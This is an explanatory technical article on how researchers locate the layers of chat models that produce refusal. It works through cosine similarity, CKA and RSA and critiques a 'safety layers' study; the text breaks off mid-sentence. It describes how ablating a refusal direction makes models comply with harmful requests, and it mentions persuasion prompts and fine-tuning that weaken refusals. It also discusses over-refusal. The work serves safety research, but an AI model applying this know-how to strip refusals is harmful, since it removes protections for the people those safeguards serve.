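# Can representational similarity scores show which layers of a language model produce refusal?

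## What it means to locate refusal in a layer

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, and researchers call this behavior refusal. A refusal is usually a short message like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A model may fail to refuse a harmful request that someone has cleverly reworded, or may refuse a harmless one that sounds dangerous. A language model is a stack of layers, often around thirty, that process the text one after another. Much safety research tries to identify which layers produce refusal.

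A popular method that takes little compute is to run sets of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations (the numbers that each layer passes on), and look for the layers where the activations for the two sets differ most. Researchers measure the difference with a similarity score, usually cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two activation vectors. Two other scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), compare the arrangement of whole sets of activations. Researchers then attribute the model's safety behavior to the layers with the largest difference. Whether that attribution is correct depends on what it means for a single layer to "produce" refusal, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a model handles a prompt.

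### From a prompt to the residual stream

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The standard description of what happens next comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A layer reads this vector and adds to it twice. First its attention part adds an update $a_\ell$, then its feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP) adds an update $m_\ell$:

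$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Layer 5's output is therefore still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, so an activation recorded "at layer 20" includes contributions from all the layers before it.

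Attention is the only part that moves information from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible next token.

Software wraps the user's request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that includes a few tokens after the request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. With a fixed template, every prompt ends in the same token, whatever the request. This makes the last token a convenient place to compare prompts. In models such as Llama and Qwen, which handle word order inside attention, the vector at that position starts out identical for every prompt, so any difference there in later layers must have come through attention from earlier tokens. The model also predicts the first word of its answer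 from this position.

The choice of token position affects what a study finds. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. According to the paper's online summary, deleting the template tokens after the request also made the models refuse much less, which suggests that refusal sometimes takes shape only at those tokens. The position can also vary by model within one study, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which uses the last token for Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

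### Scoring refusal

Any claim about which layer produces refusal requires a way to measure refusal. The simplest is a keyword match, which searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a keyword match along with Llama Guard 2, a second language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The two measures can disagree when an experiment disturbs a model's activations, because the model sometimes then produces gibberish. The keyword match counts gibberish as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, while Llama Guard 2 labels it safe because it contains nothing harmful. Partly for this reason, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, switched to the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer actually provides the harmful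 content.

Both methods require the model to write out an answer, which is slow when an experiment covers every layer and hundreds of prompts. A faster score uses only the first token, and it works because refusals are so formulaic. In one set of 91 refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, 87 opened with "I'm sorry, but I". Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, who study models that accept spoken requests, give a typical definition:

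$$G(x) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{p_{\text{comply}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ is the total probability that the answer to prompt $x$ starts with a refusing opener, such as "I'm", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and $p_{\text{comply}}(x)$ is the total for complying openers, such as "Sure", "Here" or "Certainly". $G$ is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, so it is positive when a refusing opener is more probable than a complying one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, $G$ averaged 6.85 for harmful requests. At that value, a refusing opener is more than 900 times as probable as a complying one.

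The first-token score $G$ is a good proxy for refusal when it is far from zero, but it is less reliable near zero. On 180 answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of $G$ matched a judge's verdict 81% of the time, and 97% of the time when $G$ was above 3 or below −3. On the answers that Foo and Lee obtained after an intervention, whose scores were close to zero, agreement was only 70%. A change in $G$ may also leave the answer unchanged. Interventions that lowered $G$ by similar amounts in two models turned three quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

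Using the first token to measure refusal requires extra care in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that such a model favors openers like "Okay" whether or not it later refuses. One option is to score the first token of the visible answer, after the reasoning has ended.

### Contrast sets and the difference-in-means direction

Nearly all of this research starts from contrast sets, two collections of prompts whose activations the researcher compares. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at a fixed token position, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

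$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_\ell(x)$$

with $H$ for the harmful prompts, $B$ for the harmless ones and $h_\ell(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$. The result is the difference-in-means direction. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found one such direction that controlled refusal. When they subtracted each activation's component along it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added the direction, the models refused harmless ones.

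This is still the usual method, though the prompt sets vary. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 everyday instructions from Alpaca. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead sorts prompts by what the model did, and subtracts the average over answered prompts from the average over refused ones. The two methods can capture different things. A well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a direction computed from those two sets may reflect the content of the request, the coming refusal, or both. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by steering a model (adding a direction to its activations) while asking it whether a harmless request could cause harm. The model generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction, but switched to saying that the request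 could cause harm when they added the harmfulness direction.

The subtraction gives a different vector for every layer and position, so the researcher has to pick one. For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues picked the vector from layer 12 of 32, at the fifth position from the end. They then removed that vector from the residual stream at all 32 layers.

### Three claims in "refusal is in layer 12"

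It would be easy to read that 12 as an address. The experiment supports something weaker, namely that layer 12 is a good place to *measure* a direction that matters somewhere in the network. "Refusal is in layer 12" could mean any of the following:

- A classifier can read harm or refusal from the activations at layer 12.
- Layer 12's own weights compute refusal: its attention or feed-forward part adds something to the stream that was not there before.
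- Intervening on the activations at layer 12 changes whether the model refuses.

Each can be true without the other two. In a hypothetical model with ten layers, layer 3 detects a dangerous request and writes a mark for it into the residual stream at the request's own tokens. Layer 4 writes the same mark if it is missing. Layer 5's attention copies the mark to the last prompt token, where layer 8 converts it into a signal that makes the model more likely to output "I'm sorry". No later layer erases the mark.

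At layer 9, a classifier on the last token detects harm perfectly because the mark is still there. But layer 9 contributes nothing to the refusal, and erasing the mark there is too late to change the answer. Layer 3 contributes to the refusal, but a classifier on the last token detects nothing there, and switching the layer off has no effect because layer 4 compensates. Layer 2 does no relevant computation and a classifier has nothing to detect there, but adding the mark to the last token at layer 2 still produces a refusal, because the mark stays in the stream until layer 8 uses it.

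Real models show the same mismatches. Foo and Lee could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.997. Yet removing the difference-in-means direction at layer 8 alone lowered $G$ by only 0.10, while removing it at layer 16 alone lowered $G$ by 7.10. The harmless prompts came from templates, which probably made them easier to recognize. But that doesn't explain why removing the direction had about seventy times the effect at layer 16, since the requests were equally easy to tell apart at both layers. Foo and Lee think the layer 16 result shows where $G$ depends on the direction, but leaves open where the model computes refusal.

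A classifier can detect harmful prompts from a model's activations even if the model rarely refuses them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports this for Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model with a different architecture and little safety training. The classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.95 at 61 of the model's 64 layers. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar finding within a single model, where 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

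There is also evidence for the opposite case. Prakash and colleagues found internal features that activate on a harmful prompt only after an experimenter suppresses other features, much as layer 4 backs up layer 3 in the imaginary model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects, found middle-layer activations that influenced the model's answer even though a classifier could barely read the count from them.

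The claim about a layer's own weights is the hardest to test, because the stream mixes each layer's contribution with those of earlier layers. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, therefore examined the updates $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ separately in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its chat-trained version. They converted the stream into token scores before and after each update and measured how far the update shifted those scores toward refusing words. Harm was already readable in the base models, and chat training did not systematically make it more so. In all 18 pairs, however, training changed how strongly the feed-forward parts pushed toward refusal on harmful prompts. The median share of that push coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Such scores are less trustworthy in early layers, because they apply the model's final output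 step to a half-finished stream, and early layers may prepare a refusal in a form that this step cannot yet detect.

Removing weights is a more direct test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) searched three models for the smallest run of layers in which deleting refusal-related weights harms refusal as much as deleting them everywhere. In each model, this run was a few layers long and lay somewhere between the middle third and the upper half of the stack. These layers are earlier than the late layers where Weng and colleagues measured the strongest push, though the models and methods differ.

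The answers sometimes differ within one model. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. Refused and answered prompts differed most along the harm direction at layer 9. Steering along that direction restored refusal most often from layers 5 to 10, with a peak of 93% at layer 8. The component that contributed most to the refusing words was in layer 18, the last one. Reporting any one of these as "the refusal layer" would be misleading, because each is right in only one of the three senses.

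### What depends on the answer

Which sense matters depends on what the layer will be used for. Monitoring requires only that the signal can be read from the layer, whether or not the model itself uses it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from a model's own harmfulness activations. On prompts that used persuasion to get past the safety training of the model Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content.

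Steering a model toward or away from refusal depends on the third claim, but researchers often choose the layer based on the first. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing needless refusals of emotional messages, takes its refusal direction from the layer where a classifier best separates refusal from compliance, which it calls the "refusal-sensitive layer". Steering with that direction may well work, but the classifier's success is weak evidence that it will. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this for truthfulness in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They broke one layer's activations into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how much a truth classifier relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers,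 while removing features that only the classifier relied on flipped about 6%.

Freezing weights depends most heavily on locating refusal correctly. Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its refusals even when the data look harmless, and one proposed remedy is to freeze the weights responsible for refusal during fine-tuning. This protects refusal only if those weights produce it, which is the second claim. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four methods for finding such weights select the same ones when the harmful prompts change. For the three methods that select individual weights or neurons, the regions found with ten different prompt collections mostly shared between 28% and 72% of their combined contents. The fourth method selects whole layers and starts from cosine similarity, and they could not reproduce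 its published result.

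## How cosine similarity, CKA and RSA are computed layer by layer

Cosine similarity can compare any two activations from a layer, but CKA and RSA compare two sets of activations and require that the same prompts produced both. Papers report all three as "similarity", and even cosine similarity has several versions that measure different things.

Here are four prompts with invented activations at two layers of a model. Each activation has three coordinates instead of the usual thousands.

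| Prompt | Set | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | harmless | (2, 2, −1) | (2, 1, −2) |
| How do I open a bank account? | harmless | (2, −2, −1) | (2, −1, −2) |
| How do I threaten someone with a knife? | harmful | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |
| How do I break into someone's bank account? | harmful | (2, −2, 1) | (2, −1, 2) |

The first coordinate is the same for every prompt. The second depends on the topic (positive for knives, negative for banks) and the third on harm (positive for harmful prompts). Topic affects the activations more than harm does in the early layer, and less in the late layer. Every activation has length 3, because $\sqrt{2^2+2^2+1^2}=3$. A real model spreads these distinctions over many coordinates, but the scores are computed the same way.

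### Three uses of cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the two harmless prompts in the late layer, it is (4 − 1 + 4)/9 = 0.78.

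Most similarity profiles average this number over many pairs that take one prompt from each set:

$$S_{\text{pairs}}(\ell)=\frac{1}{|B|\,|H|}\sum_{x\in B}\sum_{y\in H}\cos\big(h_\ell(x),h_\ell(y)\big)$$

In practice researchers sample the pairs. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws 500 harmless pairs, 500 harmful pairs and 500 mixed pairs from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, then computes each pair's cosine similarity at the last token in every layer. The example has only four mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one harmful prompt. Their cosines in the late layer are 0.11, 0.11, −0.11 and −0.11, which average to 0, far below the 0.78 for the two harmless prompts.

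In the early layer, mixed pairs (one harmful prompt and one harmless) average 0.33, while the two harmless prompts score only 0.11. The mixed pairs score higher because half of them share a topic and the two harmless prompts do not. The average for mixed pairs means little without the average for harmless pairs, and both depend on which prompts the researcher chose.

The cosine gap is the average angle for mixed pairs minus the average angle for harmless pairs. In the late layer, these angles are 90° and 39°, so the gap is 51°. In the early layer, the gap is −16°. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) plots 500 pairs of each kind. The calculation establishes only that the activations differ where the curves separate, but the paper takes that point as direct evidence of "safety layers".

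A researcher can also average the activations first, then take one cosine between the harmless mean and the harmful mean. In the early layer these means are (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1), and their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, nearly twice the 0.33 that the pairs gave. Averaging cancels the topic coordinate, so this version reflects only the distance between the centers of the two sets, while the pair average also falls when prompts within each set are scattered. With real data, the two versions may therefore pick different layers as least similar. The choice matters for methods such as *COSMIC* (2025), which selects the 10% of layers with the lowest cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts, on the grounds that they "likely encode more refusal-specific behavior". *COSMIC* then evaluates candidate refusal directions by their effects in those layers.

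The third use of cosine similarity compares directions instead of prompts. The difference-in-means direction is (0, 0, 2) in the early layer and (0, 0, 4) in the late one, so their cosine is exactly 1. The harm difference points the same way in both layers, although it doubles in size and becomes larger than the topic difference. Comparing directions across layers makes sense because all layers read from and add to the same residual stream. But a low cosine is hard to interpret, because the later layers may have replaced the earlier signal or added a different one that happens to separate the same prompts.

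Many papers avoid this problem by comparing two directions within one layer. *HARC* (2026) compares the harmfulness direction, taken at the end of the user's request, with the refusal direction, taken at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine peaks around layer 12 and drops from layer 20 on. The two directions are most alike at the peak, but harmful and harmless prompts may be furthest apart at a different layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) instead measures the cosine between each prompt's activation and a harm direction learned for that layer. In a Llama-3.1-8B model, this cosine is near zero for harmful prompts up to about layer 8 and reaches 0.4 or more by the last layers.

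The term "refusal direction" can refer to different vectors. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages each prompt's activations over all the template tokens after the user's message, or over the model's entire written reasoning, instead of taking them from a single token position. Two directions with a low cosine can also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built steering vectors for the same purpose in several ways. In all three models tested, the optimized vectors were almost at right angles to the difference-in-means vectors, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04, but changed behavior about as much.

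### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares how two layers arrange a set of prompts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* because the coordinates of two networks generally don't correspond. CKA measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities.

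Take $n$ prompts and put one layer's activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per prompt. The Gram matrix $K=XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. A second layer gives $Y$ and $L=YY^\top$ in the same way. The centering matrix $C=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, applied on both sides, has the same effect as subtracting the average activation from every row before taking dot products. With the prompts in the order of the table above, the centered Gram matrices are:

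$$CKC=\begin{pmatrix}5&-3&3&-5\\-3&5&-5&3\\3&-5&5&-3\\-5&3&-3&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad CLC=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the early layer (left), the entry for the sharpened knife and the threatening knife is 3. It is positive because both are on the same side of the average. In the late layer, that entry is −3.

The numerator of CKA is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products:

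$$\text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KCLC)$$

Each row contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the sum is 128 and HSIC is 128/9. CKA then divides by what each matrix scores with itself, and the factor $1/(n-1)^2$ cancels:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{tr}(KCLC)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KCKC)}\;\sqrt{\text{tr}(LCLC)}}$$

Both traces in the denominator are 272, so CKA is 128/272 = 0.47. Two layers with the same arrangement would score 1. This is linear CKA, the most common form. Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity measure, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the main alternative gave similar results in most of their experiments.

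Centering changes the score considerably. Without it, the score would be 0.73, because the first coordinate is the same for all prompts and adds 4 to every entry of both matrices. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, tested the effect of centering when one of the two matrices comes from labels. Across candidate matrices, they correlated alignment to the label matrix with the accuracy of the classifier built on each candidate. For one dataset, the correlation was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without.

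We can use labels for harm in the same way. We label each harmless prompt −1 and each harmful one +1, collect the labels in a vector $y$, and use $yy^\top$ in place of $L$. CKA with $yy^\top$ is 0.24 for the early layer and 0.97 for the late one.

Refusal studies typically use a few hundred prompts and activations with thousands of coordinates. Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis fail in this setting because they stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of one layer's activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with this property is identical for every pair of layers when the activations have at least as many coordinates as there are prompts and no prompt's activation is a linear combination of the others'.

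### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models but had no way to match recording sites to model units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of distances instead, in *Representational similarity analysis*. To compare two layers, the researcher computes the distance between the activations of every pair of prompts in each layer, then correlates the two lists of distances. Four prompts make six pairs. The table below uses ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Ranks are in brackets, and tied values share their average rank.

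| Pair | Early layer | Late layer | Harm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmless | 4 (3.5) | 2 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| Both harmful | 4 (3.5) | 2 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| Knife harmless, knife harmful | 2 (1.5) | 4 (3.5) | 1 (4.5) |
| Bank harmless, bank harmful | 2 (1.5) | 4 (3.5) | 1 (4.5) |
| Knife harmless, bank harmful | 4.47 (5.5) | 4.47 (5.5) | 1 (4.5) |
| Bank harmless, knife harmful | 4.47 (5.5) | 4.47 (5.5) | 1 (4.5) |

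The usual comparison is Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks. Subtracting the average rank of 3.5 leaves (0, 0, −2, −2, 2, 2) for the early layer and (−2, −2, 0, 0, 2, 2) for the late one. The products of matching entries sum to 8 and the squares in each list sum to 16, so the correlation is 8/16 = 0.5.

The last column is a hypothesis table. It predicts that prompts from the same set are close together and prompts from different sets are far apart, and it contains no activations. Its rank correlation is 0 with the early layer and 0.87 with the late one. A researcher can also write tables for rival hypotheses. One that predicts distances based on topic has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the early layer and 0 with the late one.

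Rival tables, such as one for topic, help check whether a layer's match with the harm table reflects harm. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) give an example of what can go wrong without them in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a brain response to redness looks like a response to ripeness. Likewise, if all the harmful prompts were about knives and all the harmless ones about banks, the harm and topic tables would be identical, and RSA could not distinguish them.

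Ties cause a smaller problem. A harm table has only two values, and Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that Spearman's correlation tends to give such coarse tables higher scores than more detailed and more accurate ones. They recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, which is the number of pairs of distances that the two tables put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, offer a faster alternative called $\rho_a$. In the example, the harm table orders only 8 of the 15 pairs. The late layer matches it on all 8, so $\tau_A$ is 0.53, the highest value possible with this harm table.

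Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that linear CKA is identical to a form of RSA that squares the Euclidean distances, centers both distance tables and takes the cosine between them. For the example, this gives 0.47, the same as the CKA above, but skipping the centering gives 0.79. Finding the same layer with both CKA and RSA is therefore much weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

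### The same prompts on both sides

Both CKA and RSA pair the rows of two tables by position, so row 1 of each must come from the same example. Kornblith and colleagues define their measure for "the same $n$ examples", and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also requires the rows to line up. This requirement is easy to overlook because software will return a number for any two matrices with the same number of rows.

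A CKA score is meaningless if the rows of the two matrices don't correspond. The late layer's CKA with itself is 1, but it drops to 0.47 if the second copy lists the same four activations with the middle two swapped. The same problem arises when one matrix holds activations from 100 harmful prompts and the other from 100 unrelated harmless prompts. Row 17 of the first has nothing to do with row 17 of the second, so the score depends on the order of the prompts in the two files. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, since any two activations from one layer can be meaningfully compared.

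Matching the prompts one to one makes the calculation valid. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), for instance, compares activations within 213 matched sets of four prompts, though it uses cosine similarity. But CKA on matched sets doesn't measure how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are. Suppose each harmful prompt's activation is its harmless partner's plus one fixed vector, as in both layers of the example. Centering removes that vector, so CKA between the two sets is 1 however long the vector is. The score is therefore unaffected by the difference-in-means direction, which most refusal researchers look for.

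Three kinds of comparison are valid:

- Layer with layer, on the same prompts. A low score between neighboring layers means that the arrangement of prompts changed there, for whatever reason.
- A model before and after training, at the same layer and on the same prompts. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this use of CKA for one network with two sets of weights. Comparing a base model with its chat version in this way shows where training rearranged the prompts most.
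- Layer with hypothesis table.

Only the comparison with a hypothesis table uses information about which prompts are harmful. The other two become more informative when a researcher computes them separately for harmful and harmless prompts and compares the results. The two sets should be the same size, because CKA is biased when the sample is small. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator can remove that bias completely.

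### What each score ignores

Every similarity score stays the same under certain changes to the activations. The table lists four such changes. A rotation turns all of one layer's activations together, and a mean shift adds the same vector to each of them.

| Score | Length of single activations | Uniform scaling of a layer | Rotation of a layer | Mean shift | A change it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
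| Cosine between prompts | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts | Harmful prompts' activations grow longer without turning |
| Cosine between directions from two layers | counts | ignored | counts | ignored | The harm difference doubles in size |
| Linear CKA | counts | ignored | ignored | ignored | Every prompt moves toward refusal by the same amount |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and ranks | counts | ignored | ignored | ignored | The same, and any growth in distances that keeps their order |

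Whether rotation or a mean shift affects RSA depends on the distance it uses. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes RSA as unaffected by rotation, while *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists its original form as affected. That form uses one minus the correlation between two activations instead of Euclidean distance, and rotation changes this correlation. Klabunde and colleagues also list the original form as unaffected by a mean shift, but this is true only if the shift adds the same number to every coordinate. For example, adding 4 to only the third coordinate in the late layer raises the correlation between the two harmless prompts from 0.85 to 1.

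Mean shifts matter most for refusal because steering is a mean shift, and Arditi and colleagues used it to make models refuse harmless requests. In the late layer of the example, adding (0, 0, 4) to every prompt's activation moves the harmless prompts exactly to where the harmful ones were. Yet CKA and Euclidean RSA between the original and shifted activations are both 1, so at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, neither score reflects an intervention that can reverse the model's behavior.

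Cosine similarity between prompts has the opposite weakness, since it changes with shifts unrelated to harm. Adding 4 to the first coordinate of every late-layer activation shrinks the cosine gap from 51° to 21°, although the distances between prompts stay the same. Real activations often have a large shared component like this, which is one cause of anisotropy.

Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two separately trained models, because their coordinates have no common meaning, but within one model it can hide a change that affects refusal. If fine-tuning rotated the harm signal into a direction that later layers don't use, the model might stop refusing while CKA at that layer stayed at 1. RSA also ignores the size of distances, because it compares only their ranks. Multiplying the third coordinate by ten in the late layer leaves that layer's correlation with the harm table at 0.87,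 because harmful and harmless prompts were already further apart than prompts within each set.

A harm signal can disappear with little effect on CKA. Williams and colleagues (2024) showed that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two sets of activations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones is only one of those tasks. Setting the third coordinate to zero in the early layer removes all information about harm, but CKA between the original and altered activations is still 0.97 because topic accounts for most of the variation. Doing the same in the late layer, where harm dominates, lowers CKA to 0.24.

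## Finding safety layers from cosine similarity, and an attempt to replicate it

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the cosine gap as the first step in locating refusal. They concluded that a few neighboring layers in the middle of a chat model, which they named the safety layers, are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They wanted to find which layers a developer should freeze during fine-tuning so that the model keeps refusing. In 2026 another team repeated the procedure with different prompts and got much the same similarity profile but different boundaries for the safety layers.

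### The cosine stage

Shen Li's team studied four small chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-2B-IT and Phi-3-mini. They took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token in every layer. They then drew 500 random pairs of harmless prompts and 500 random pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt, and plotted the average cosine similarity of each kind of pair and the gap between the two averages.

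The 500 harmless pairs use 100 prompts, each appearing in about ten pairs, so a few unusual prompts can shift the whole curve. The precision of the average depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of pairs.

The profile had the same shape in all four models. The two curves overlapped in the first few layers. Over the next layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs, and the gap widened quickly before leveling off. Shen Li's team took the layers where the gap opens and widens as a first estimate of the safety layers. In their interpretation, the model processes both kinds of prompt the same way at first and begins to process them differently in the safety layers.

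The flat start of the profile is weak evidence for the first half of that reading. The vector at the last token starts out the same for every prompt, so every pair has a cosine close to 1 until attention brings in information from the request. The two curves at the last token would therefore coincide even if the model had already encoded at the request's own tokens that the request was dangerous.

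The layers where the gap widens are more informative than the layers where it is large. A large gap at layer 25 may be left over from layer 10, but the gap can grow only if some layer changes something. That change may have nothing to do with harm, because the angle between two activations also widens when a layer shrinks a component that all prompts share. In the earlier invented example, a layer that only removed the shared offset would raise the gap from 21° to 51° and look like a safety layer.

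As a control, Shen Li's team also repeated the analysis on the pretrained versions of three of the models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet had chat training. (Phi-3 has no public pretrained version.) None of the three showed the gap, so the team inferred that safety layers come from alignment, the training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

This control rules out the explanation that any language model would separate these two sets of prompts to the same degree just because their words differ. The pretrained models may still represent harm, since Weng and colleagues could read harm from base models about as well as from their chat-trained versions. Cosine similarity depends on all the coordinates at once, so a small but consistent difference can disappear among larger ones. The invented early layer had a cosine gap of −16° even though one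 of its coordinates separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly.

The safer conclusion is that chat training increases the difference between these two sets of prompts relative to other differences between prompts. But besides refusal, chat training teaches a model to follow instructions and to treat the template tokens as the start of its own turn, and either could change the model's representation at the last token. A chat model trained only on helpful answers, with no examples of refusal, would be a better control.

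### The scaling stage

Shen Li's team consider the cosine stage too imprecise to fix the boundaries of the safety layers, because the gap opens gradually and no particular angle marks the first or last safety layer. To settle the boundaries, they multiplied all the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant α, assuming that a value above 1 strengthens whatever those layers contribute to safety and a value below 1 weakens it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, multiplying the weights of layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 29 to 9.

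Scaling the weights by 1.2 increases a layer's update to the stream by much more than 20%. In a Llama model's feed-forward part, the input goes through two weight matrices, and the product of their results goes through a third. Scaling all three by 1.2 makes the update roughly 1.2³, or 1.7, times as large. In the attention part, two of the four matrices determine what the layer copies between tokens, and scaling them multiplies the update by 1.44. Scaling the other two concentrates attention more heavily on the tokens that already receive the most. These changes compound across six neighboring layers. The drop from 29 to 9 is good evidence that the intervention affects refusal, but much weaker evidence that layers 7 to 12 normally compute it, because the later layers receive a stream unlike any they received in training.

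The model gave only 29 harmful answers at the start, so it is hard to compare many candidate ranges by counting them. Shen Li's team therefore counted the *harmless* prompts that the model refuses instead. Chat models tend to refuse innocent questions that contain a dangerous-sounding verb, such as how to kill a Python process. The team call this over-rejection (others call it over-refusal) and assembled 721 prompts to test for it.

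Over-refusal is related to how a model handles harm. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* studies three chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations for 100 malicious and 100 ordinary prompts, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The classifiers mostly grouped these with the malicious prompts. The researchers also converted activations from the middle layers into words. Ordinary prompts produced words of agreement, malicious prompts produced words of refusal, and over-refused prompts produced a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately". Over-refused prompts therefore lie close to the border between answering and refusing, where a small disturbance in either direction can change the model's response. This makes them a sensitive measure but not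 a selective one, because almost any disturbance can have this effect.

To find where the safety layers end, Shen Li's team held the first layer $i$ of the range fixed and extended the range one layer at a time. Write $R_\alpha(i,j)$ for the number of over-rejection prompts that the model refuses when they scale layers $i$ to $j$ by α. The last safety layer is then

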